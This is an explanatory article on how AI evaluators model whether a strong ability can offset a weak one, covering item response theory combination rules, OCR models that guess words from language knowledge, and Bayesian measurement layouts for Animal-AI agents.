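# Compensatory capabilities in AI systems: when a strong ability can offset a missing one, and how to test whether abilities are independent

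## What it means for one ability to make up for another

Most tasks require several abilities, and AI systems are seldom equally good at all of them. A system that is weak in one ability may still succeed because it is strong in another, or it may fail however strong its other abilities are, because the weakest one limits the result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes this distinction from decision theory, where a way of combining criteria is compensatory if a high score on one can offset a low score on another, and non-compensatory if a low score on any critical criterion holds down the whole result. Researchers who evaluate AI now use the same terms for how a system's abilities combine on a task.

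Suppose a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, has to summarise a badly scanned contract. It reads degraded print poorly, but its training data included a great many contracts. On page 3, a smudge covers half a line, leaving only "indem" and "harmless" legible. The model knows contract language well enough to infer that one party will indemnify the other and hold it harmless. Page 7 was scanned on the wrong side and came out blank, so anything the model writes about its contents is invented, even if it reads like a contract.

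An item is a single question or task that a system passes or fails, such as "What notice period does clause 14 set?" A demand is how much of one ability an item requires. A smudged clause demands more reading ability than a clean one, and *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) similarly gives the blur of an image as an example of a demand. An ability is the highest level of one kind of demand that the system can reliably meet. The margin is the ability minus the demand, so it is negative when the system falls short. An ability profile lists a system's levels on several abilities without averaging them. If the contract reader has level 2 in reading degraded print and level 5 in contract language, its profile is (2, 5), which makes it an uneven system. If clause 14 demands 3 of the first ability and 2 of the second,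 the margins are −1 and +3.

### A weak ability and an absent one

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model uses its knowledge of language to fill in words it sees poorly. They studied DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses the image of a page into a small number of visual tokens, the units of data through which the image reaches the part of the model that writes text. Fewer tokens mean a coarser view. They rendered 112 English pages as images and replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape ("butterfly" became "breadflutter"), which left the pages about as easy to see but much harder to guess. With the fewest tokens, precision fell by 11.2 points, from 88.0% to 76.7%. With more tokens it fell by 3.6 points, and with the most by only 0.6. The model had relied most on language where its view was poorest, as one would expect if a strength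 were offsetting a weakness.

On pages of random letters, where there is no context to guess from, precision was about 20% with the fewest tokens and 62% with the most. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Ancient Greek and Arabic print in *Reading or Guessing?* and noted that such drops could reflect trouble with unfamiliar strings of characters as well as the inability to guess.

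Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025), in *olmOCR 2*, found that a bug had removed every blank page from the training data of their document reader, and that the resulting model invented text when given one. Putting blank pages back into the training data fixed the problem. More knowledge of language would not have helped, because there were no words to recover and the correct output was no text. The model's benchmark score was 78.5 both before and after the fix, so nobody could have detected the problem from the score alone.

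A blank page is a missing input rather than a missing ability, but it has the same effect on the task. A model with no image input, given a perfect scan, is in the same position as a good reader given the blank page 7. Neither can apply any knowledge of contracts, because no information from the page gets through. A strong ability can offset a weak one only when some information does. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit in a training scheme for reading damaged identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. The scheme rewards a model for writing out characters that are legible, or partly hidden but still recognisable to a person, and for leaving a space where a character is beyond recognition. A small model trained this way scored about 28 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on accuracy without invented content, which suggests that models can learn when to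 stop guessing.

Knowledge of contract language can make up for illegible text in only some parts of a smudged page. A few legible letters are enough to make "hold harmless" nearly certain. But "thirty days" and "ninety days" are about equally likely in a contract, and the number of days may be the one fact the reader of the summary needs.

### The chance of success with one ability

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, describes how the chance of passing an item depends on the margin. The curve is S-shaped. Far below the demand, a little more ability hardly helps, and far above it there is little left to gain; most of the change happens around the point where ability and demand are equal. With ability θ, demand d and margin m = θ − d, the usual logistic form is

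$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

If clause 14 tested nothing but reading, the contract reader's margin of −1 would give it a chance of 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. If the clause tested nothing but contract language, the margin of +3 would give 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. Each further unit of margin multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. At a margin of zero the chance is exactly one half, which few people would call reliable; a 90% chance takes a margin of about 2.2. (Some versions add a factor that makes the curve steeper or flatter.)

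Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) build on this curve in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Two language models use written rubrics to grade each test item's demands from 0 to 5, and a statistical model then infers the abilities from the record of passes and failures. If an item's demand for an ability is 0, that ability drops out of the calculation for that item.

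But clause 14 tests both abilities, so the curve for one ability is not enough to predict the chance of success. If the weaker ability sets the limit, the chance stays at 0.27 or below. If the surplus of contract knowledge offsets the shortfall in reading, the chance could be well above one half. The formula that turns several margins into one chance is called the combination rule, and there are several candidates. Prunty and colleagues give an everyday example of each extreme. Structured planning can make up for a poor memory for things one meant to do, but a person who lacks the procedural memory to carry out the learned actions of driving cannot drive, even with excellent spatial reasoning.

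### Three claims that sound alike

"Strong abilities make up for weak ones" can mean at least three things:

- Within a task, a surplus of one ability offsets a shortfall in another.
- Across systems, those that are good at one thing tend to be good at another.
- In an overall score, a high mark cancels a low one.

None of these three implies another. The first is about what happens on a single item, the second is about a population of systems, and the third is about a formula that someone chose.

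Two abilities can be correlated across systems even when neither can make up for the other. Burden and colleagues inferred the abilities of 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which simulated agents look for a reward in a three-dimensional arena. Agents that were better at navigation also tended to have better visual ability. The researchers still multiplied the two abilities when predicting success on a task, because an agent must be able to both see the reward and reach it. This rule was an assumption based on knowledge of the task, but it is hard to dispute here.

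One ability can also make up for another when the two do not go together across systems. Liang and colleagues compared PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional text recogniser, with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which is about a hundred times larger. PaddleOCR-v5 read random letters with 89.5% precision, only 4.9 points lower than on natural text, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 51 points. Qwen2.5-VL 7B has much more knowledge of language, yet it was the worse reader once guessing stopped working. In DeepSeek-OCR, that same kind of knowledge was helping the model read. Two systems cannot establish a trend, but they do show that a strength can help with a weakness in one model without the two abilities rising together across models.

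*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 57 of the 100 points, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new information in long-term memory. The points for mathematics offset the missing points for memory in the total, but this does not mean that skill in mathematics helps GPT-5 with a task that requires it to remember last week's conversation. Prunty and colleagues explicitly separate these two kinds of compensation. Their method has one setting for how abilities combine on a test item and another for how far strengths may cancel weaknesses when they rate a system for a job. They describe the second as an assumption for the decision, not a property of the measurement.

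An evaluator can also refuse to let good results on one task cancel bad results on another, even when one ability does make up for another within a task. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, constructs the case of a law firm that tries out a research assistant on two kinds of request. After review by lawyers, 1 memo in 200 is defective for the first kind and 18 in 200 for the second. The pooled rate is under 5%, but the firm judges each kind separately and rejects the assistant for the second, regardless of any strengths that may have rescued weak drafts.

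*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, reads this as a sign that abilities reinforce each other, and then questions simple averages of ability scores. The doubt may be right, but the correlation is weak support for it, because a common cause that raises every ability would produce the same pattern without any reinforcement.

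### Offsetting, another route and outside help

Success at a task despite a weak ability does not show that a strong ability offset it. The strong ability may have offset the weak one by degree, as when a model reads part of a smudged word and infers the rest. But the model may also have used a method that does not need the weak ability at all. For example, if a contract is a published standard form that the model has memorised, the model can correctly "read" even a blank page, provided that the parties changed nothing. Prunty and colleagues suspect something similar in programming, where people rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. Task demands based on how a person would do the work may therefore misdescribe what the machine needs.

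An outside aid may also have done part of the job. It could be a separate text recogniser, a search function, a database that holds what the model cannot retain, or a program that tracks objects the model would lose. Such aids do not always help. Karamolegkou and colleagues passed the output of seven text recognisers to a language model, which corrected it without seeing the page. The correction significantly improved the output of four recognisers in Greek but worsened the output of six in Arabic.

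These kinds of compensation respond differently when conditions change. Offsetting by degree should weaken gradually as the scan gets worse, and should depend on the size of the surplus. Success by an alternative route should depend little on scan quality, but should fail abruptly when the contract departs from the standard form. Success through an outside aid lasts as long as the aid is available. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) illustrates the last point with two invented systems that both score 80% on retrieving information. Without their aids, one drops to 65% and the other to 20%. The first system had an ability that the aid extended, while the second relied on the aid mostly to make up for an ability it lacked.

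### What depends on the answer

Someone deploying a system has to predict how it will do on work that no test covered, and an average score is a poor guide. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) facing an item that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The paper predicts failure because the second ability falls two levels short. This assumes that the surplus in the third ability cannot make up for the shortfall. The item draws on only those two abilities, with margins of −2 and +3, and a rule that averaged them would give +0.5 and a chance of success of about 62%. Two deployers with the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether to give the system the work, depending on which rule they used.

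Offsetting also changes what the failures look like. Where a text-recognition system that cannot guess would leave garbled letters, which a clerk will notice, one that guesses well leaves clean sentences, some of them wrong. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant for a government agency whose builders first used a small vision-language model to read scanned workflow diagrams and a ministerial order. The model produced plausible flowchart steps that were not in the image. The builders ruled it out for official rules and went back to Tesseract, a conventional recogniser, whose output was out of order but faithful to the page. The vision-language model might have been a reasonable choice for summarising the gist.

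The more serious mistake for a deployer is usually to count on compensation that does not happen, but for someone judging whether a system could do something dangerous, it is more often to overlook compensation that does. An evaluator who finds that a model plans badly may conclude that it cannot do a harmful task with many steps. That conclusion holds only if poor planning limits performance on the task, the task cannot be done without planning, and nobody can attach a program that does the planning. The last condition is the hardest to accept. Prunty and colleagues profile bare models, and acknowledge that working agents come with external memory, planning modules and tools that make up for the model's limits. A low planning score for the bare model is therefore little reassurance until someone has tried the task with a planner attached.

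## Rules for combining abilities into a chance of success

Suppose clause 22 of the scanned contract is more badly smudged than clause 14. It requires level 4 in reading degraded print and level 2 in contract language. The contract reader's levels are still 2 and 5, so its margins are −2 and +3. On their own, these margins would give chances of success of 0.12 and 0.95. The combined chance ranges from 0.11 to 0.96, depending on the combination rule.

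### Adding the margins

The additive rule gives each margin a weight, adds them up and puts the total through the logistic curve. With σ(x) short for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and w for the weights,

$$P = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k m_k\Big)$$

With both weights at 1, the total for clause 22 is +1 and the chance of success is 0.73. Prunty and colleagues use the mean of the margins instead of the sum as their fully compensatory baseline, which gives +0.5 and a chance of 0.62. They use the mean because items differ in how many abilities they draw on. A system with a margin of +1 on everything would have a mean of +1 on every item, but its sum would be +2 on an item with two demands and +8 on an item with eight, as if the second item were far easier.

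The additive rule is easiest to understand in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A margin of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1, and a margin of −2 means odds of about 1 to 7.4. Adding margins multiplies the odds, so together these two give odds of 20 to 7.4, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 0.73 chance of success. The rule suits tasks in which two abilities contribute to the same step, such as recognising a half-legible word, where the letters and the context both narrow down what it could be.

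The rule came out of educational testing. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) traces it to Mark Reckase. *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* (Spray, Davey and colleagues, 1990) reports that in 1985 Reckase fitted an additive model with two abilities to a mathematics test from the ACT, an American college entrance exam. The testing version gives each item a single difficulty instead of one demand per ability, but the prediction is the same because the weighted demands add up to one number. So nobody can tell from passes and failures alone how much of an item's difficulty lies in reading and how much in contract language. Finding out requires grading the demands separately, as Prunty and colleagues do with their rubrics.

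### Multiplying the chances

Under the product rule, each ability has its own chance of doing its part, and the system succeeds only if every part succeeds:

$$P = \prod_k \sigma(m_k)$$

For clause 22, this gives 0.12 × 0.95, or about 0.11. Tamano and colleagues illustrate the rule with the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A learner who can solve equations but cannot handle fractions will fail, and so will one with the opposite weakness. They note that many problems in public records of pupils' work carry several skill labels of this "and" kind.

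Sympson in 1978 and Whitely in 1980 proposed the two original versions. According to Tamano and Mochihashi (2026) in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, Whitely fixed the steepness of every curve at one, while Sympson let it vary by item and skill. In Tamano and Mochihashi's simulations, Whitely's simpler version was enough to infer the skills in most cases.

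As Spray and colleagues point out, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. However much the contract reader knows about contracts, its chance on clause 22 cannot pass 0.12. Below that ceiling, more of the stronger ability helps a little, which is why some psychometricians prefer to call the rule "partially compensatory". A system with margins of +1 and +1 has a chance of 0.53, and one with +0.3 and +4 has 0.56. The second system needed 3 extra units of one ability to make up for a loss of 0.7 in the other. If its first margin had been low enough, no increase in the second would have made up for it.

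The chance of success falls quickly as a task makes more demands. If a task has ten separate parts and the system has a 90% chance on each, the product is only 0.35. Giving an absent demand a margin of zero would wrongly halve the product, because that margin counts as a chance of one half. Burden and colleagues avoided this in their test of whether simulated agents understand that hidden objects still exist. They set the factor for that ability to 1 whenever nothing in the scene was hidden.

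Multiplying the parts' chances of success is exact only if the parts fail independently once the abilities are known. This hardly matters for clause 22, where the overall chance stays between 0.07 and 0.12 however much the failures overlap. But with ten parts that each have a 90% chance of success, the overall chance could be anything from 0 to 0.90.

Wang and Nydick (2014), in *Comparing Two Algorithms for Calibrating the Restricted Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model*, observe that product models often describe the thinking behind test items better than additive models do, yet few researchers use them, partly because the item parameters are hard to estimate. The difficulty arises because, although a pass shows that every part went well, a failure doesn't show which part went wrong.

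### Letting the weakest ability decide

The strict minimum ignores every margin except the lowest:

$$P = \sigma\big(\min_k m_k\big)$$

Clause 22 gets 0.12, almost the same as under the product rule. The two rules give different results when several margins are similar. For the task with ten parts at 90% each, the strict minimum gives 0.90, while the product gives 0.35. The minimum suits tasks whose parts fail together, where a system that meets the hardest demand nearly always meets the others. The product rule is a better fit for a long chain of steps that can each fail separately.

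Prunty and colleagues use a softer version, with one parameter, τ (tau), that sets how much the weakest ability counts. With K for the number of abilities the item demands, and leaving out a constant that they add to every item,

$$P = \sigma(z), \qquad z = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_k}\Big)$$

The formula first converts each margin to e to the power of minus τ times the margin, which is large for a shortfall and small for a surplus. It then averages these numbers and uses the logarithm to turn the average back into a margin. For clause 22 at τ = 1, the shortfall of −2 becomes 7.39 and the surplus of +3 becomes 0.05. Their average is 3.72, almost all of it from the shortfall. The logarithm of 3.72 is 1.31, so z is −1.31 and the chance of success is 0.21.

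As τ increases from zero, z moves from the mean of the margins toward the lowest margin. The chance for clause 22 falls from 0.62 near τ = 0 to 0.55 at τ = 0.1, 0.32 at τ = 0.5, 0.21 at τ = 1 and 0.16 at τ = 2, and approaches 0.12 as τ grows further. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after simulations with invented agents, and leave open whether real tasks behave this way. At τ = 1, the combined odds are the harmonic mean of the separate odds, an average that gives small values the most influence.

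At any τ above zero, z cannot exceed the lowest margin by more than log(K)/τ, however large the other margins are. At τ = 1 with two abilities, that limit is 0.69, so unlimited knowledge of contracts would raise the chance on clause 22 only from 0.212 to 0.213. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 6.9, which hardly restricts z.

Averaging can raise the predicted chance of success when an item demands more. On a clause that tested only reading, a margin of −2 would give a chance of 0.12. Adding a demand for contract language that the system meets easily raises it to 0.21. Under the product rule, an extra demand can never raise the chance. This effect could mislead someone who compares simple items with complex ones, but it is not a serious fault when most items draw on about the same number of abilities.

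Spray and colleagues had already written down a formula that joins two rules through one parameter, μ. For two abilities, and with no allowance for guessing, it is

$$P = \frac{e^{m_1+m_2}}{1 + e^{m_1+m_2} + \mu\,(e^{m_1}+e^{m_2})}$$

At μ = 0 this is the additive rule, and at μ = 1 it is the product. They first allowed μ only these two values, then estimated it by a fitting procedure that could return values in between. At μ = 0.5, clause 22 gets 0.20. Both τ and μ describe partial compensation, but a large τ leads to the strict minimum, while μ = 1 gives the product.

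### Taking another route

If a task can be done in more than one way, and each way uses only one of the abilities, the system fails only when every way fails:

$$P = 1 - \prod_k \big(1 - \sigma(m_k)\big)$$

Clause 22 would follow this rule only if knowledge of contracts were enough without any reading, for instance because the clause is standard and the model can recite it. The chance of failing by both routes would then be 0.05 × 0.88, or about 0.04, so the chance of success would be about 0.96.

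That figure is generous because it assumes the system can try both routes and recognise which of the two answers is right. A system can do this when writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, because it can see one method fail and try another, but it usually can't when summarising a contract. If the contract reader chose a route at random and stuck with it, its chance of success would be the average of 0.95 and 0.12, which is 0.54.

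Educational testing has a counterpart in cognitive diagnosis, a family of models in which a learner has either mastered a skill or not. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (2026) sets out the two basic versions. In the DINA model, a learner should pass if they have mastered all the skills an item requires. In the DINO model any one of them is enough, and the formula is again one minus a product. (The N in both names stands for "noisy": learners sometimes slip on items they should pass, and sometimes guess right on items they should fail.)

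### Why a sum is not an "or"

The table gives the chance of success under each rule for three pairs of margins. The first pair comes from clause 22. The second has the same total, split evenly, and the third combines a very large surplus with a very large shortfall.

| Rule | +3 and −2 | +0.5 and +0.5 | +8 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
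| Product | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Strict minimum | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Alternative route | 0.96 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |

Burden and colleagues describe the product as a numerical version of a logical "and", and an additive formula as a version of "or". Tamano and colleagues match the words to the models in the same way. The "and" is fair, but the "or" is misleading because a weak ability still lowers the sum. If the contract reader's margin in reading fell from −2 to −6 while its margin in contract language stayed at +3, its chance of success under the additive rule would drop from 0.73 to 0.05. If contract language instead gave it a second route that did not involve reading, its chance would still be 0.95. The results also differ when both abilities fall slightly short. With both margins at −1, the additive rule gives 0.12, while having two alternative routes gives 0.47.

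The word "compensatory" has the same ambiguity. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* (2021) defines a compensatory model as one in which a person needs to master only one of several attributes, and gives the example that anxiety and depression can each cause insomnia. This is an "or" rule, in which one attribute is enough and doesn't have to be stronger to make up for the lack of another. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method* likewise calls the DINO model fully compensatory. For Reckase and Spray, a compensatory model adds abilities together. Anyone who reads that a task is compensatory should check the formula before drawing conclusions about what a weak system can do.

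The last column of the table shows a more basic problem with the additive rule. A shortfall of 6 means a chance of about 1 in 400 for that ability alone, but a surplus of 8 elsewhere raises the total to 0.88. The formula sets no limit on how much a surplus can offset a shortfall. On a scale that starts at 0, a model with no image input has level 0 in reading print. If a page requires level 3, the model's margin is −3. With a margin of +4 in contract language, the additive rule would give it a 73% chance of reading a page that it cannot see. The rule may be a good approximation when the print is smudged, but not when the model cannot see the print at all.

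Guessing can hide the difference. Spray and colleagues include a floor in both their formulas, which is the chance of passing an item with no ability. On a question with four options, the floor is about 0.25, which raises clause 22's chance under the product rule from 0.11 to 0.34. An evaluator who left out the floor might mistake the extra passes for compensation.

One task can also require several rules. To work out when a contract ends, a model may have to read a smudged notice period and then add it to a date. In the reading step, strong vision may make up for weak knowledge of contract language, or the reverse, but neither ability helps with the arithmetic. If the additive rule gives a 0.73 chance of reading the period correctly and the chance of getting the arithmetic right is 0.90, the chance of completing the whole task is 0.73 × 0.90, or about 0.66.

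### Task, system or both

Burden and colleagues multiply vision and navigation for every agent in the Animal-AI contest. They treat the rule as a property of the task that is the same for every system, which is reasonable for many tasks. Prunty and colleagues go further by using one value of τ for all their test items and all six AI systems they profile, even though they say that tasks differ in this respect. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also apply one rule at a time to all 1,040 of their planning problems and every model. They find that a product of two abilities gives the best balance of fit and simplicity.

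The product rule does not account for one skill replacing another, which can happen with the equation with fractions. A learner who never understood fractions but has a calculator can rewrite it as 0.2x + 0.3 = 2x and get 0.167, while the exact answer is 1/6. If the marker accepts 0.167, skill with decimals has replaced skill with fractions, and the product rule no longer describes the item. The rule still holds if the marker requires a fraction. Whether a system can compensate for a missing ability therefore depends on which methods the task accepts and whether the system can use any of them.

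Burden and colleagues met the same difficulty in an experiment where one team invented 30 artificial agents and a second team, which did not know how they worked, inferred their abilities from their results. The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. Its model could not detect the "fraudsters", agents that passed tests of understanding hidden objects without having that ability. They used tricks that the model did not account for, such as going to where the reward was last visible.

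So the rule depends on both the task and the system, including the system's tools. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method* accounts for this by mixing the "all skills" and "any skill" predictions, with a weight that can vary both by item and by group of learners with similar skills. This requires estimating more weights. Spray and colleagues allowed for something similar when they wrote that nobody had shown whether the additive or the product model better describes how people answer items, and that each might be right in different circumstances.

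Pooling many systems under one rule can produce a result that is true of none of them. For example, a hundred models might all have the contract reader's margins on clause 22. Half have to read the clause, so they follow the product rule. The other half have memorised the standard wording and can either recall it or read the clause. The first half pass 11% of the time and the second half 96%, which averages 54%. A soft minimum with τ at about 0.1 would fit that average well and suggest that contract knowledge partly offsets poor reading in all hundred models. None of them actually works that way, and the predicted pass rate would be almost five times too high for models in the first half.

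## Modelling how one ability depends on another

All the combination rules start from a separate margin for each ability and differ only in how they combine the margins. This works if an evaluator can measure each ability without interference from the other, but fails if one ability is a prerequisite of the other, because every test of the dependent ability also tests the prerequisite.

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. An agent that sees a reward roll behind one of three walls needs object permanence to go looking for it, and memory to pick the right wall. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which describes the simulated arena behind the Animal-AI contest, groups object permanence and working memory into a single level of tasks. That level was difficult for every agent, and for children aged 6 to 10. A low score on that level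 doesn't show which of the two abilities is missing.

Burden and colleagues therefore ask whether the abilities are independent before choosing how to combine them. If they are independent, the analyst adds them if they compensate for each other and multiplies them if they don't. If they are not independent, the analyst draws an arrow from one to the other and writes a formula for that arrow.

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of remembering where a reward went, and a 0.9 chance of acting correctly on a hidden reward that it does remember. It will find the reward 45% of the time. An analyst whose model omits the dependence on memory would treat these tasks as pure tests of object permanence and estimate that ability at 0.45. A developer who relied on this estimate would work on the wrong ability, because perfect object permanence would raise the success rate only to 50%, while perfect memory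 would raise it to 90%.

The omission can also make the two abilities appear to compensate for each other. Suppose the analyst tests memory separately, gets 0.5, and then predicts the result on a new hidden-reward task labelled with both demands. The product rule gives 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23, because it counts the weak memory twice, but the agent passes 45% of the time. The additive rule happens to give exactly 0.45, since a chance of 0.5 means a margin of zero, which adds nothing to the total. The analyst would then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the abilities are compensatory.

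### Four meanings of independence

Burden and colleagues do not define independence, and the word can mean at least four things when people apply it to abilities.

| Sense | Two abilities are independent if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | systems with more of one do not tend to have more or less of the other | ability estimates for many systems |
| Demands | items that require more of one do not tend to require more or less of the other | demand ratings for the items, without any systems |
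| Prerequisites | neither needs the other in order to work | systems that have one and lack the other, in both directions |
| Changes | altering one leaves the other as it was | an experiment that alters one and measures both |

An arrow in a model like Burden and colleagues' means that one ability is a prerequisite for another, not just that the two are correlated. Vision and navigation levels were correlated across the Animal-AI agents, for example, but no arrow joins them.

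The tasks in a test can combine the same demands regardless of which systems are tested, so demands that occur together don't show that one ability depends on another. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the Melting Pot contest, which tests how well groups of AI agents cooperate. Of the 16 demands the organisers listed for its 51 scenarios, choosing partners, coping with time pressure and dealing with ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios. No amount of data from those scenarios could show which of the three abilities an agent lacked. Prunty and colleagues merged 16 abilities into eight because of similar but less extreme overlaps.

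One clear exception, such as an agent that reliably finds hidden rewards with no memory, is enough to refute the claim that one ability strictly requires another. A lack of exceptions is weaker evidence, because developers seldom build systems that have one ability and entirely lack a related one. The order in which a system learns abilities may help show whether one depends on another. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on small models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The researchers controlled which parts of the training material were prerequisites for others, so they could check whether estimated dependencies between abilities predicted the stages of learning. Without such control, an ability that always appears later may just be harder, rather than dependent on the earlier one.

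Changing one ability and measuring another doesn't show on its own whether the second depends on the first. An agent with more memory than it needs could lose a little and still find every hidden reward, even though memory is a prerequisite. The second ability can also get worse when it doesn't depend on the first. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that further training on mathematics often makes a language model forget other things. The extra training causes this loss, so the loss doesn't mean that the other abilities depend on mathematics.

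### Inside a measurement layout

A measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow has a formula for how one quantity affects the probability of another. Burden and colleagues built a simple layout for 69 tasks from the Animal-AI contest and fitted it separately to each of the 68 agents.

Some of the starting quantities describe the item: how small the reward is, how far away it is, whether it starts behind the agent, and whether it is to the left or right. The others describe the agent: its vision and navigation levels, any preference for turning left or right, and a noise level for results that nothing else explains. Each ability is measured in the same unit as the demand it meets, so an agent with a navigation level of 2.5 has an even chance, considering navigation alone, of reaching a reward 2.5 units straight ahead.

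The layout then works out an intermediate performance for each ability, which nobody observes directly:

$$P_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\big(\text{navigation} - \text{distance} \times (1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{behind}) + \text{side effect}\big)$$

$$P_{\text{see}} = \sigma(\text{vision} - \text{smallness})$$

"Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one beside it and 1 for one behind it, so a reward directly behind the agent counts as 1.5 times its actual distance. The side effect is positive for a reward on the agent's preferred side and negative for one on the other side.

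One of the agents, Juohmaru, had an estimated navigation level of 2.50 and a vision level of 0.92. For a reward 2 units directly behind it with a smallness of 0.5, the effective distance is 3, so the navigation margin is −0.5 and navigation performance is 0.38. The vision margin is +0.42 and vision performance is 0.60. Multiplying the two performances gives 0.23. Mixing in a constant according to the agent's noise level then raises the predicted chance of success to 0.29.

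To estimate the levels, we work backwards from the agent's results. In the layout, every level of vision and navigation is equally likely at first. The formulas give the probability of the agent's record of passes and failures for each combination of levels. Bayes' rule then assigns more weight to the combinations that make this record more probable. In practice, a sampling program draws a few thousand plausible combinations, whose average and spread give the estimate and its uncertainty.

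This kind of modelling can separate two abilities without a separate test for each. If an agent fails to reach a large reward far away, its navigation is probably poor. If it misses a tiny reward close by, its vision is more likely to be the problem. If it misses a tiny reward far away, either ability could be at fault, but its other results help to interpret the failure. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. It needs results from only one agent, whereas a standard item response model has to compare many.

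Two agents with similar scores got very different ability profiles. The agent ocorcoll-AI passed 39% of the tasks and had estimated levels of 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision. The agent cocel passed 36% and had levels of 0.25 for navigation and 1.07 for vision. These estimates were rough because there were so few tasks. The standard deviation for cocel's vision level was 0.51, on a scale that ends at 1.9.

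The researchers also tested how well the layout predicted held-out results. They set aside a random fifth of the tasks, estimated the abilities from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of a pass and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout scored better than always predicting the agent's average pass rate.

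It had no such advantage for agents that nearly always passed or failed. Burden and colleagues explain that these agents' results have little variation to predict. The published formula may also contribute. Even the highest possible vision level of 1.9 gives only a 0.87 chance of seeing the largest reward and a 0.50 chance of seeing the smallest, so the layout could not predict the 99% pass rate of the contest's winner.

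### Memory and hidden objects

The second layout of Burden and colleagues has an arrow between abilities. It covers 2,188 tasks, some with hidden rewards and many with visible ones, and seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, and four kinds of movement. With t for how long the reward is out of sight and n for the number of places where it could be, the formula for object permanence is

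$$P_{\text{OP}} = \sigma(\text{memory} - t) \times \sigma(\text{object permanence} - n\,t)$$

The arrow leads from memory performance on an item to object permanence performance on that item. It does not connect the two ability levels, which start out unrelated. An agent can therefore have a high level of object permanence that never shows in its performance because its memory is too poor.

Because this formula is a product, the chance of success on an item that demands both abilities is the same as under the plain product rule with memory as a separate factor. The arrow shows that a failure on a hidden-reward task may be a failure of memory. It also limits memory's effect to items where something is out of sight.

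When one ability depends on another, a model need not multiply the two performances. According to Burden and colleagues, performance on the first ability can instead be a term in the margin of the second. Suppose a memory performance of 0.5 takes one unit off the margin for object permanence. An agent whose object permanence alone would give it a 0.90 chance of success then has a chance of 0.77, compared with 0.45 under multiplication. If its margin were +5 before the deduction, its chance would be 0.98, whereas multiplication would never allow more than 0.50. Establishing that one ability depends on another therefore doesn't settle whether a surplus in one can offset a shortfall in the other.

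The analysts used this layout when they correctly described about three quarters of the 30 invented agents. They knew the tasks but not the agents. The designers had simulated the agents' results, mostly from simple rules. For instance, one agent passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with it.

The table gives the root mean square error for each ability, on a scale where each ability's full range is 1. The right-hand column covers the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features the analysts had included in their layout.

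| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents within the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Moving on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Using platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Using ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The tasks were meant to measure object permanence, but the error for that ability was more than a quarter of the scale across all the agents. Including every relevant feature in the layout halved this error but increased the error for vision.

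The layout worked best for agents that had object permanence and one planted weakness. For the agent that failed at lava, it estimated the ability to avoid lava at 0.08 and the abilities to use platforms and ramps at 0.99 or above. It also identified agents with poor eyesight, trouble with ramps or a strong preference for one side. It gave wrong results when the agent's weakness was not included in the layout. One agent usually failed when the object hiding the reward was bright green, but the analysts had not included colour and concluded that the agent had a slight problem with lava.

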